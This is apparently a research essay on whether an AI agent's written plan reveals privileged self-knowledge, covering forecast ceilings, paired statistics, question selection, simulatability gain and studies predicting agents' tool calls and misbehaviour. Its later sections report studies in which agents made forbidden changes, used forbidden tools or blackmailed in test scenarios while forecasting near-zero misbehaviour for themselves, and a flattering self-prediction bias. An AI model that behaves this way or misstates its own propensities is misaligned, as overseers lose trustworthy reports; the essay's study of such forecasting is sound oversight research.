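The plan gets 12 more questions right than B without records where other agents split, and 7 fewer where they mostly agree, so it is only 1 point ahead overall. That small lead doesn't show that the agent has no special information about itself. B may be better at predicting what agents usually do, which would hide an advantage the plan has on the steps that vary.

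### How high a score is possible

To measure how predictable the agent is, the experimenter runs it a second time on every task. The two runs give the same answer to 82% of the questions. The ceiling, now measured as a percentage of correct answers instead of a correlation, must then be between 82% and 90%.

For each question, let p be the probability of the agent's more common answer, so p is between 0.5 and 1. The best forecast is that answer, which is right with probability p, so the ceiling is the average of p over all the questions. Two runs agree when both give the more common answer or both give the rarer one, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². This probability averages 0.82 over the questions.

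The lower bound comes from subtracting the probability of agreement from p. The difference is (1 − p)(2p − 1), which is never negative when p is between 0.5 and 1, so the average of p is at least the average agreement, 82%. It is exactly 82% if the agent gives the same answer each time to 64% of the questions and chooses between two answers with equal probability on the other 36%. The best forecaster would then get all of the 64% right and half of the 36%.

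The upper bound on average p comes from the probability of agreement, 1 − 2p(1 − p), which grows slowly at first and then faster as p rises from 0.5 to 1. For a given average p, agreement is therefore lowest when every question has the same p, so the average p compatible with 82% agreement is highest when all questions are equally predictable. Solving 1 − 2p(1 − p) = 0.82 gives p(1 − p) = 0.09, so the upper bound is 0.9.

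Always guessing the most common answer scores 64%, so a forecaster who knows more can gain at most 18 to 26 points. Forecasting from the plan gains 7 points, which is 27% to 39% of the possible gain. B with 20 trajectories gains 11 points, or 42% to 61%.

Four runs per task would narrow the range. If the agent chose between two answers with equal probability on 36% of the questions and always gave the same answer on the rest, its four runs would split 2–2 on 13.5% of all questions. If it gave its more likely answer with 90% probability on every question, the runs would split 2–2 on 4.9%.

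When a question has many possible answers, such as which file the agent will open, the same reasoning shows that the ceiling on a forecaster's accuracy lies between the agreement rate and its square root. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* reports 13% agreement for Llama at the third step, so even a perfect forecaster would be right at most about 36% of the time.

The ceiling may be much lower on the split questions. If five agents all toss a coin on a question, they split 3–2 in 62.5% of cases, so choosing questions that divide the agents also tends to choose unpredictable ones. In the coin-tossing case, the target is unpredictable on 180 of the 500 questions. If the other agents are unpredictable on the same 180, about 112 of these would be among the 150 split questions, and even a perfect forecaster would get only about 62% of the 150 right. B's 60% with trajectories would then be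 almost as good as possible. The experimenter should therefore also report how often the target's runs agree on the split questions alone.

### How certain the gap is

On the 150 split questions, the plan and B without records are both right on 44 and both wrong on 38. Only the plan is right on 40, and only B is right on 28. The plan's accuracy is therefore higher by (40 − 28) / 150, or 8 percentage points.

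Both forecasters answered the same questions, so the uncertainty should come from the difference on each question. Miller recommends this paired method for comparing models, as does *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025). The difference is +1 on 40 questions, −1 on 28 and 0 on the remaining 82. Its variance is the average of the squared differences minus the square of the average difference:

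(40 + 28) / 150 − 0.08² = 0.447

The standard error is the square root of 0.447 / 150, or 0.055. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 10.7 points, on each side of the gap, so it runs from about −3 to +19 points. Predictions from the plan could be much more accurate than B's on these questions, or slightly less accurate.

Pairing usually narrows the interval because the same questions tend to be easy for both models. It makes little difference here because the plan's successes and B's are only weakly related on questions where other agents differ. Treating the scores as independent would also give −3 to +19.

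The plan also trails B with trajectories by 6 questions, or 4 points. If these two forecasters disagreed on as many questions as the first pair, the interval would run from about −15 to +7 points. So this test couldn't establish that the records help B beat the plan either.

### How many questions the test needs

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a standard formula for the number of questions a paired comparison needs:

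N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / gap²

The 1.96 comes from using a 95% interval, and the 0.84 from choosing 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size if it is real. With a variance of 0.447 and a gap of 0.08, N is about 550. Kotawala suggests reporting the actual number of questions divided by the required number, which here is 150 / 550, or 0.27. A ratio below 1 means that the test is too small to detect such a gap reliably, not that the forecasters are equally good.

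If 30% of the questions continue to split the other agents 3–2, getting 550 such questions would take about 365 tasks instead of 100. The observed 8-point gap may also be an overestimate, so it is safer to decide in advance how large a gap would matter. Detecting a 5-point gap would take about 1,400 split questions.

Some common calculators return the number of questions per group for two independent groups. A user who then reduces that number to allow for pairing can end up with far too few questions. Kotawala shows that this shortcut gives about half the right number when the scores are close. In this example it would give about 275.

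Even 550 is probably too few, because the questions come in related groups. If the agent can't get the code to run, this may affect whether it reproduces the bug, runs the existing tests and writes a new one. Three wrong forecasts would then have one cause, but the calculation treats them as three independent pieces of evidence.

Miller's solution is a clustered standard error. The experimenter subtracts the average gap from each question's difference and adds up the results within each task. The experimenter then squares each task's total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides it by the number of questions. On three real benchmarks, the clustered standard error was 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times as large as the ordinary one. Kotawala found that clustering by subject increased the number of neighbouring pairs on one leaderboard that the benchmark couldn't reliably tell apart, from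 4 out of 9 to 6.

The required number of questions grows with the square of the standard error. If clustering made the standard error 1.2 times as large, the interval would widen to about −5 to +21, and the test would need about 790 split questions. Adding tasks would therefore improve precision more than asking ten questions about each run.

Scoring the forecasts against several runs of the agent would also help, but only by reducing the uncertainty that comes from variation between runs. In an example where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, Miller calculates that sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third. Sampling four cuts it by half, and sampling more can't cut it by more than two thirds.

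### Keeping the selection fair

The choice of the 150 questions in the example depends only on what five other agents did. If the experimenter instead kept only questions on which the target departed from the majority, where self-knowledge would be most impressive, a forecast of what most agents do would be wrong every time and score 50 percentage points below a coin toss.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used a less extreme selection of this kind. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly, using either the target's own activations as it read the question or a different model's. On the full test sets, the target's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a classifier that had actually learned to predict the other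 model's success would usually be right about the target too. Ashuach and colleagues argue that this could hide private knowledge, so they also tested the classifiers on just the questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

Among those questions, the target's own activations did better in all nine comparisons on the factual ones, closing about 5% of the gap to a perfect score, but gave no advantage on the mathematical ones.

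This kind of selection could exaggerate the agent's advantage when applied to plans. Suppose the target and B each answer "yes" on 80 of 100 questions, independently of each other. The target's plan always says "yes", which shows no self-knowledge, and is right 80 times. B predicts that the target will answer as B would, and is right 68 times. If we score only the 32 questions where their answers differ, the plan is right on half of them and B on none, so the gap grows from 12 percentage points to 50.

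Ashuach and colleagues took some care over this problem, training the classifiers on all the questions and applying the selection only in the test. They also argue against one alternative explanation based on differences between the full and selected sets. The same selection produced no advantage in mathematics, which also supports them. But in a test of plans, the experimenter can avoid the problem by using other agents to choose the questions.

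Selecting questions by the forecasters' results is just as misleading. If the experimenter kept only the 78 of the 150 split questions that B without records got wrong, as "hard questions", the plan would score 51% and B 0%. Keeping only the 66 that the plan got wrong would give B 42% and the plan 0%. Even dropping the questions on which both forecasters were right or both were wrong, which seems neutral, would increase the plan's lead from 8 points to 18.

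B also shouldn't be one of the five agents that determine the split. In a 3–2 split, each agent has on average a 40% chance of being in the minority, compared with at most 20% on the other questions. If B forecasts by imagining what it would do itself, choosing 3–2 splits would favour questions on which B's habits are a poor guide. Including a model closely related to B could cause the same problem to a lesser degree.

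The experimenter can still run the target repeatedly and remove questions on which its behaviour is unstable, since this selects for consistency rather than for particular answers. The experimenter should use separate runs for filtering and scoring, because otherwise chance agreement between a few runs would make the target look more predictable than it is. The list of questions should be final before anyone compares the forecasts with the target's steps.

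## Testing whether the plan helps an outside predictor

In the invented test, the agent's plan predicted its steps less accurately than model B did where most agents behave alike, and more accurately where they differ. Such a plan could be less accurate overall and still contain information about the agent that B lacks. The experimenter can test for this directly by giving B the plan and checking whether B's forecasts improve.

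B forecasts the agent's steps on each task under three conditions, each in a new conversation. In the first, B gets only the task description, instructions and tool list. In the second, it also gets the agent's plan. In the third, it gets a different model's plan for the same task instead. On the 150 split questions, B was right on 72, and the plan was right on 40 that B got wrong. B would get 112 right if it followed the plan on those 40 and kept its own answer on the rest.

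Any sensible plan might help B, for example by pointing out that the bug is in a file that already has tests. An improvement over no plan therefore isn't enough to show that the agent's plan contains information particular to this agent. Suppose B gets 350 of the 500 questions right with no plan, 365 with the other model's plan and 375 with the agent's. The agent's plan adds 25 correct answers and the other model's plan adds 15, so only the difference of 10 suggests that the agent's plan contains such information.

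The agent should write its plan in a separate branch, so that neither plan appears in the runs B forecasts. Otherwise the agent's plan would become part of its instructions, and seeing it would help B in a way that seeing the other model's plan wouldn't.

### Simulatability gain

This procedure adapts the one in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which tested explanations instead of plans. Mayne and colleagues gave 18 models questions with two possible answers, such as whether an employee was likely to leave a company soon, and each model explained its answer. A predictor then saw the question, the model's answer and a similar question, perhaps about an employee who had been at the company longer. It predicted the model's answer to the second question, once without the explanation and once with it.

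The 7,000 pairs of questions came from seven datasets on health, business and ethics. Except in the ethical dilemmas, the two questions in a pair differed in at most two details. Five models acted as predictors, and the main results average over them.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared forecasts made with and without an explanation, but not all later work did. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) measured only how well people could predict a model after reading its explanation, so its scores include correct predictions they could have made without the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses both kinds of forecast, as does *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), which tested human readers as well as models.

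The simulatability gain is the predictor's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without. Mayne and colleagues divide this by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. This is a gain of 9.55 points out of a possible 27.50, or a normalized gain of 34.7%, which means the explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors.

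All 18 models had a positive normalized gain, from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The gain varied more by subject than by model, averaging 42.8% on questions about diabetes and 6.0% on dilemmas about self-driving cars, where some models' explanations made the forecasts worse.

The formula measures gain against a perfect score, but even the best predictor will sometimes be wrong if the model's answers vary. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and estimated that a predictor that knew each model's usual answers would reach a normalized gain of only 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. With agents, it would be better to replace the 1 in the denominator with the ceiling, meaning the accuracy that such a predictor would reach. In the invented test, B's rise from 70% to 75% covers 17% of the distance to a perfect score, but 25% of the distance to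 a ceiling of 90% and 42% of the distance to a ceiling of 82%.

The gain also depends on which model is predicting. With explanations, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, a normalized gain of 34%, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 79.4% to 84.2%, a normalized gain of 23%. A plan that helps a weak predictor may therefore help a strong one much less, so the experimenter should report each predictor's gain separately.

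### Another model's explanation

Some of the gain had little to do with the model being explained. When the model's answer stayed the same on the second question, predictors without the explanation wrongly expected it to change 17% to 39% of the time. With the explanation, they made this mistake 12% to 20% of the time. Almost any argument for the original answer might have had some of this effect.

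Karvonen and colleagues saw a similar shift when Claude Opus 4.8 read a tool's descriptions of a model's activations. Opus became more likely to predict that editing a prompt would make no difference. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that made no difference and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did. If most of the edits had made no difference, the tool would have looked useful. A plan could shift B's predictions the other way, towards more activity, because plans mostly list things to do. The experimenter should therefore report B's accuracy separately for steps the agent took and steps it didn't take.

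To measure how much of the gain any explanation would give, Mayne and colleagues replaced each target model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the original question. An explanation for a different answer would probably have misled the predictors for that reason alone.

The table gives the normalized gain for the top three models in each family.

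| Target's family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Uplift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The uplift is statistically clear in every family, but small. Explanations from other models gave 88% to 95% of the gain that the target's own explanations gave. The uplift is measured on the normalized scale. Since the predictors were right about 71% of the time without an explanation, it amounts to roughly 5 to 12 more correct forecasts per 1,000.

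The source of the explanation mattered in one case where GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her short time at the company. Sonnet emphasized her low salary and junior position, given her age and degree. In the second question, she had a higher degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors predicted each model's second answer correctly when they read that model's own explanation and incorrectly when they read the other's.

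Mayne and colleagues attribute the uplift to privileged self-knowledge. The models' hidden reasoning can't account for all of it, because with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2's and Sonnet's own explanations still had advantages of 8.9 and 3.4 points over each other's. But the comparison left out predictors from the explainer's family, so the set of predictors could differ between the two conditions. The predictors' accuracy with explanations ranged from 77% to 84%, so a change in the set could shift the average by as much as the uplift. In a test of plans, the same predictors should read both plans.

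Other evidence on privileged access is mixed. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that a trained model explained its own behaviour better than an external explainer did. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained models to answer questions about themselves more accurately, but concluded that the improvement was not direct evidence of introspection.

A one-point uplift would be very hard to detect with agents. Suppose replacing the other model's plan with the agent's changes whether B is right on 10% of questions. Detecting a one-point difference would then take about 7,800 questions by the formula Kotawala gives, or more than 1,500 tasks with five questions each. Related questions within a task would raise that number.

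### Explanations that mislead

In 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a self-driving car should continue ahead, killing four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that a car shouldn't actively redirect harm. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, killing the men.

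The label is a little too strong, because it depends only on forecasts made with the explanation. Some predictors may have been wrong without the explanation too, and some of the models' answers may have varied by chance. For plans, a better measure would be how often B is right without the plan and wrong with it.

This number matters to people who approve plans, because they are in B's position. More detailed explanations may not lower it. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour in free text, and found that the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

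### From explanations to plans

Nobody appears to have published this test with agents' plans, and adapting it would require several changes. An explanation gives reasons for an answer the predictor already knows, and the predictor has to work out what those reasons imply for a different question. But a plan states the behaviour B is trying to forecast, so B can copy it. If B copies the whole plan, its score will equal the plan's, and the test will add nothing to a direct comparison.

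Hase and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in explanations that give away the answer. They split the cases by whether a reader could get the answer from the explanation alone, measured the gain in each group, and averaged the two gains. The same split is useful for plans, even though a plan isn't at fault for stating the answer. "Reproduce the bug with a short script" directly answers whether the agent will reproduce the bug, but B has to infer whether the agent will also write a permanent test. If the agent's plan helps more than the other model's on questions that require inference, it must contain more than a list of correct steps.

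Hase and colleagues' method groups questions by whether the reader gets the right answer from the explanation. With plans, this would separate correct statements from false ones, so the experimenter should instead group the questions by whether the plan states an answer at all, and do so before looking at what the agent did.

Another option, closer to the original study, is to have B read the agent's plan for one bug report and forecast the agent's steps on a slightly altered version, such as one where the user has supplied a script that reproduces the bug. B can't copy the plan word for word, but it can use the agent's stated reasons.

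Choosing the other model's plan is also harder than choosing its explanation. Mayne and colleagues could require both models to have given the same answer, but an agent that is still planning hasn't done anything to match. Selecting models afterwards because their steps resembled the agent's would favour plans that happened to be right. It is better to let the agent take a few steps before anyone writes a plan, and to give the other model the same log, so that both plans start from the same known behaviour. The plans should also be about equally long and detailed, since a vague plan would help B less, whoever wrote it.

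B also starts with less information about the agent than the study's predictors had about their targets, because those predictors were given the target's answer to a nearly identical question. When Mayne and colleagues removed that answer from the baseline, the smallest Qwen model went from the lowest gain in its family to the highest. That model almost always chose the same answer, so the predictors could learn a lot from a single example. Similarly, an agent's plan might help B only by revealing that the agent always writes a new test, which its past runs would also show. B should therefore read some of the agent's past trajectories in all three conditions.

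### When the wording identifies the agent

A plan can also help B by revealing which model wrote it. Suppose Claude models tend to run the existing tests before editing, and B can identify their writing style and predict this habit. B's forecast would improve even if the plan never mentioned tests. The other model's plan would lack this clue, so the agent's own plan would help B more, and that advantage would look like self-knowledge.

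Models' styles are distinctive enough to make this a real possibility. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chat models had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. A classifier given the words in random order still scored 88.9%, and one given only formatting, such as headings and bullet points, scored 73.1%.

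Having another model reword the plans removes only part of the clue. When Sun and colleagues had a different model paraphrase the texts, accuracy was still 91.4%, and it fell to 58.1% when the model summarized each text in a paragraph. Reducing each plan to answers to fixed questions would probably remove more of the clue, but also the reasons and details that B might have used.

These figures probably overstate the danger for B, because the classifiers trained on 10,000 texts from each model, all from 2024 or earlier, while B would read only one short plan. But B might have an easier task, since it could compare the plan's style with the agent's writing in the past trajectories.

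The simplest precaution is to tell B, in all three conditions, which model the agent runs on. Recognizing a plan's style then gives B no new information about the agent. It could still lead B to rely more on the agent's plan and dismiss the other plan because a different model wrote it, so the experimenter should also have a third model rewrite both plans in the same format and introduce them to B in the same words.

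A further check is to give B a plan that the agent wrote for a different bug. This plan has the agent's style and may reveal its general habits, but it doesn't forecast the run in question. If it improves B's predictions as much as the plan for the right bug does, the improvement comes from information about the agent in general, not from its plan for this task.

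## What comparisons on agents have found

No published study appears to have compared agents' free-text plans, written in a separate branch, with outside predictors' forecasts of the same runs. The nearest work covers parts of this comparison. Engineers trying to make agents faster have measured how well models predict an agent's next tool call, and Blandfort and Pawar compared several ways of forecasting how often agents misbehave.

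### Predicting the next tool call

In Ji and colleagues' experiments, agents predicted their own next calls more accurately than smaller models from the same family did. The agents ran on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, which each have about 4 billion parameters. They worked on MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several searches to answer, and on the airline part of τ-bench, in which an agent uses an airline's database to handle customers' requests. The table gives the percentage of calls each predictor got exactly right.

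| Agent | Predictor | MuSiQue | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-0.6B | 4.3% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | The agent itself | 25.3% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-2B | 16.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | The agent itself | 27.4% | 44.1% |

Each agent beat its best sibling model by 10.6 to 11.8 points. But no outside predictor had more than half as many parameters as the agent, and the larger sibling always beat the smaller one. The agents may have won simply because they were the most capable models in the comparison.

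Model size could explain part of the gap. For a rough estimate, suppose accuracy rises by the same number of points every time a model doubles in size. Qwen3-1.7B is about 1.5 doublings larger than Qwen3-0.6B and scores 10.4 points higher on MuSiQue, or 6.9 points per doubling. The agent, Qwen3-4B, is another 1.23 doublings larger, so an outside predictor of its size would score about 23.2%, compared with the agent's 25.3%. On τ-bench, the estimate is 32.5%, compared with the agent's 37.2%. With Qwen3.5-4B as the agent, the estimates are 21.9% against the agent's 27.4% on MuSiQue and 41.5% against 44.1% on τ-bench.

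On this estimate, size explains between half and four fifths of each gap, leaving 2 to 6 points for everything else. I wouldn't read much into the remainder, because the estimate comes from a line through only two points and each benchmark had only 50 queries. Ji and colleagues could have run a better check by having their two agents of the same size predict each other, but they did not. They also did not train any outside predictor on the agents' calls.

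The scoring may also have favoured the agents. On MuSiQue, a call consists of the search tool's name and a query, and a predictor must match the query's wording exactly. If the agent searches for "director of Jaws", a forecast of "who directed Jaws" counts as wrong. A model is more likely than another model to match its own phrasing, but matching the phrasing doesn't help a user who wants to know what the agent will look up. Phrasing is unlikely to be the main explanation, though, because the gaps are about as large on τ-bench, where the database's rules restrict the arguments. Smaller models may also have lost points by producing malformed calls, which Ji and colleagues count as wrong.

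### Training agents to predict themselves

Ji and colleagues then trained both agents to predict their own calls. They first fine-tuned each model on successful runs and on examples of the correct next call. Next, they used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They alternated between rewarding the model for completing tasks and for predicting its own calls.

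Averaged over five benchmarks, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 29.1% to 44.1% after fine-tuning and to 61.2% after reinforcement learning. Qwen3.5-4B's rose from 33.2% to 48.9% and then 66.3%. Task success hardly changed. (The paper's abstract measures the improvement from the fine-tuned models, so it gives 44.1% and 48.9% as the starting points.)

Some of this improvement seems to be general skill at predicting tool calls. When Ji and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only on search tasks, its accuracy also rose on τ-bench, from 35.6% to 45.6% on airline requests and from 39.7% to 50.1% on retail ones. They suggest that the model learned skills that carry over between tasks, such as filling in common arguments. A sibling model with the same training might learn them too.

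Training may also have made the agents easier for anyone to predict, because the same weights choose the calls and forecast them. Ji and colleagues scored the siblings only against the untrained agents, so their results can't show whether this happened.

Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned each model on records of its own behaviour, and checked whether this also made the model easier to predict from other models' behaviour. After the training, the correlation between Gemma-4-31B's forecasts of its own demographic bias and its actual behaviour rose by 0.41. The correlation between other models' average behaviour and Gemma's also rose, by 0.12, because the training had made Gemma more typical. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.29. When Blandfort and Pawar gave Llama-3.3-70B the kind of training that Binder and colleagues used, essentially no gain remained after the same subtraction.

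### Tool names and exact arguments

An agent's next tool is often predictable almost as soon as it starts to reason. The table shows how often Bai and colleagues' forked copies of Qwen3-32B named the right tool when they had to make a call after the first token:

| Benchmark | Right tool |
|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several Wikipedia lookups) | 99.6% |
| BFCL (function calls) | 99.2% |
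| GAIA (research tasks) | 98.3% |
| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 83.7% |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 74.6% |

The copies got the exact arguments right much less often, between 7.6% and 83.9% of the time depending on the benchmark.

The highest scores for tool names may mean little, because the HotpotQA agent looks things up on Wikipedia and the GAIA agent relies on web search. A forecaster that always predicted "search" might do nearly as well as the copies. *DualSpec* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that research agents mostly use two actions, searching and visiting a page, about equally often. If those were the only two actions, always predicting the more common one would be right at least half the time. The lower score on τ²-bench may be more informative than the near-perfect ones, because a customer-service agent has to choose among several database operations.

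Bai and colleagues also found that the copies' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. On GAIA, the copies gave the tool name an average probability of 0.90 when they were right and 0.46 when they were wrong. A planning tool could use these probabilities to mark the least certain steps. But on τ²-bench with reasoning switched off, the average was about 0.98 in both cases, so the probabilities don't always help.

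Wrong forecasts often got the start of the call right. In 657 failed forecasts on GAIA, the first 18 tokens typically matched the agent's actual call, and those tokens often made up 35% to 50% of it. Some of this overlap is easy to predict, because a call starts with the tool's name and fixed punctuation.

Bai and colleagues designed their system to work without a second model, so these results don't include a comparison with an outside predictor. Another model that read the same conversation might name the right tool just as often.

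### Cheaper models that guess the next step

Like Ji and colleagues' work, most research on predicting agents' steps aims to save time by starting actions early, but it uses a second model to make the guesses. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) defines this second model, the speculator, as smaller and faster than the agent, because a slow guess would cancel out the time saved. As a result, the outside predictors in this literature are usually weak.

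These systems also avoid the actions that users most need to know about in advance. *Speculate with Memory* starts an action early only if it is on a list of read-only actions, such as viewing a page or querying a database. The list excludes actions such as deleting a record or placing an order, which can't be undone if the guess was wrong.

*Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) tested three sizes of GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as outside predictors on τ-bench's retail tasks. Each model guessed what the customer would say next and then which database calls the request would need. The models predicted between 22% and 38% of the calls, and the stronger ones did better. This supports the suspicion that capability explains much of the gap in Ji and colleagues' results.

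Ye and colleagues also had GPT-5 play chess with a high reasoning setting while GPT-5 on a low setting guessed its moves. At least one of three guesses was right 54.7% of the time. On HotpotQA, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, three guesses were enough up to 46% of the time. These scores aren't comparable with Ji and colleagues', which allow one guess. If the three guesses were independent and equally good, each would have been right about 23% of the time in chess and 19% on HotpotQA. (The first guess was probably better than that, since the chess predictor listed its guesses in order of confidence.)

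For chess, Ye and colleagues report that predictions were most accurate when the same model filled both roles, with different prompts. Privileged access could explain this, but so could similarity, since a good chess player can foresee many of another good player's moves without knowing anything about that player. To separate these explanations, the experiment would need a predictor that plays about as well as GPT-5 but works differently, and the reported chess games pair GPT-5 only with itself.

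Zhong and colleagues tested how well quick forecasts matched the actions of an agent, a large model that reasoned before each action. One forecast came from a small model that was allowed to reason, and the other came from the same large model without reasoning. The small model's predicted search queries were closer in meaning to the agent's than the large model's were. For page visits, the large model better predicted both the address and the instruction about what to extract.

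The difference probably comes from how much reasoning each action takes. The agents wrote 1.65 to 2.95 times as many tokens of reasoning before a search as before a visit. An agent has to write a search query itself, and a model that skips the reasoning misses the ideas that would have led to that query. When an agent visits a page, it chooses from a list of results that is also available to any predictor.

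Zhong and colleagues conclude that how well a model forecasts visits depends mainly on its capacity. But the large model was also the one being predicted, so its better forecasts could equally reflect its similarity to the agent. Telling these explanations apart would require a different large model.

The search result affects how to interpret Ji and colleagues' experiment, because every predictor in it had to answer without reasoning. A small sibling that could reason might have narrowed the gap. But it would have used more computation than the agent's immediate guess, and Song and colleagues' definition of introspection doesn't allow an outsider more computation than the model.

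### Forecasting how often agents misbehave

Blandfort and Pawar include models as capable as the target among their outside predictors, which most of the studies of tool calls do not. But their models forecast rates of behaviour rather than individual steps.

Four of the nine evaluations involve agents. Two use τ²-bench, where an airline agent has a policy of about 1,300 words and a simulated customer keeps demanding something the policy forbids. One measures how often the agent makes a forbidden change, and the other measures how often it hands the customer over to a human. PropensityBench puts an agent under growing pressure and measures how often it uses a forbidden tool when a safe one would work. The agentic misalignment evaluation uses Anthropic's scenarios, in which a model can blackmail someone, leak documents or let someone die.

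The table shows how well each forecast predicted which situations would produce more of the behaviour. The forecasts in the first three columns come from models that read the actual task materials. The last column uses other models' measured rates instead of a forecast.

| Evaluation | Model about itself | Model about capable agents in general | Other models about themselves | Other models' behaviour |
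|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ², forbidden changes | +0.11 | −0.09 | +0.24 | −0.09 |
| τ², handing over to a human | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.21 | +0.38 |
| PropensityBench | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.28 | +0.46 |
| Agentic misalignment | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.32 | +0.30 |

On both τ² evaluations, models forecast their own behaviour better than that of agents in general. This is the closest the agentic results come to favouring self-prediction. Both evaluations have high model-specific shares, so a model had plenty to know about itself. But the evidence is weak. Each model's correlation is based on only seven situations, and two unrelated sets of seven numbers often correlate at 0.4, positively or negatively. Averaging over 11 models reduces this noise less than it would if the models had faced different situations.

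The two wins also aren't independent, because both evaluations score the same recorded runs, and an agent that hands a customer over tends not to make the forbidden change. On the separate tasks that Blandfort and Pawar used for tuning, the question about agents in general did slightly better on both measures (+0.06 against −0.01, and +0.25 against +0.22). In the table, other models' answers about themselves predict the target better than the target's own answers do on one τ² evaluation and about equally well on the other.

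Low scores on the agentic evaluations don't necessarily mean models lack self-knowledge. The predictors saw only how each task began, while a τ² run could last 40 steps and depended on what the customer said. An agent that writes a plan before its first action faces the same difficulty.

On PropensityBench, models did far worse when asked about themselves. Given only a description of the situation, every model said it would never use the forbidden tool, so its answers couldn't be used to predict where it was more likely to do so. In the agentic misalignment scenarios, models predicted rates near 0% for themselves even after reading the full emails and instructions, but measured rates reached 85% in some versions of the scenario where a person could die.

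Trial runs predicted the target's behaviour in those scenarios better than any of the forecasts did, with a correlation of +0.56. For these runs, Blandfort and Pawar had another model write new scenarios from a short description and then watched what the target did in them. Across all nine evaluations, however, the correlation was only +0.14, so trial runs aren't a dependable substitute for asking for a forecast.

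The four agentic rows average +0.14 for a model's forecast about itself, +0.16 for its forecast about agents in general, and +0.26 for other models' answers about themselves.

### Forecasts about oneself and about agents in general

Over all nine evaluations, the corresponding figures were +0.24, +0.28 and +0.35. The first two are too close to separate (95% interval for the difference −0.10 to +0.03). The third is higher partly because it averages many models' answers, which tends to cancel individual errors. Individual models' answers correlated at +0.27 with their own behaviour and +0.25 with other models' behaviour, so an outsider's answer was typically about as good as the model's own.

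Models predicted their own behaviour better when shown records of it, but an outside model given the same records did better still. With only a description of the situation, the models' self-predictions correlated with their behaviour at +0.04. Showing them their own measured rates on other cases raised the correlation to +0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, reached +0.28 with those records.

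The analyst might just have been better at using records. To check, Blandfort and Pawar had six models read one another's records as well as their own. The models reached +0.24 on their own records and +0.25 on the other models'.

A model with self-knowledge can still predict agents in general as well as it predicts itself if it answers for them by imagining what it would do. Blandfort and Pawar tried to rule this out by rewriting the instructions without the word "you". The forecasts about agents in general were no worse than the forecasts about the model itself (+0.38 against +0.37).

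I don't think this settles the matter, because a model can still work through a question that isn't addressed to it. There is some sign that models do this. When the six models predicted how well a named model would do on knowledge questions, their predictions matched their own results (+0.28) more closely than the named model's (+0.21). Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model starts answering the questions as it reads them, whichever model the forecast is about. However, this result came from the tuning data, and the self-prediction advantage they saw there largely disappeared in the final test.

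Some of the signal was specific to the model, since self-predictions still had a correlation of +0.12 with behaviour (interval +0.05 to +0.20) after accounting for how other models behaved. Most of the correlation came from the evaluations of demographic bias and of giving in to a user's objections, neither of which involves agents. It could also come from a model reading the questions in a way that the other models' average behaviour didn't capture, rather than from self-knowledge.

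Larger models were not clearly better than smaller ones at predicting themselves. Blandfort and Pawar compared six small and medium-sized models with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on four non-agentic evaluations. Self-predictions averaged +0.36 for the larger models and +0.32 for the smaller ones. Asking the larger models about agents in general instead of themselves did not lower their scores. The comparison could not include the agentic evaluations because some of the larger models almost never misbehaved in them.

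### The flattering bias

Models mostly predicted better results for themselves than for agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves. The difference was 9 points when they read the test questions. On knowledge questions, where a high score is good, they predicted slightly higher scores for themselves.

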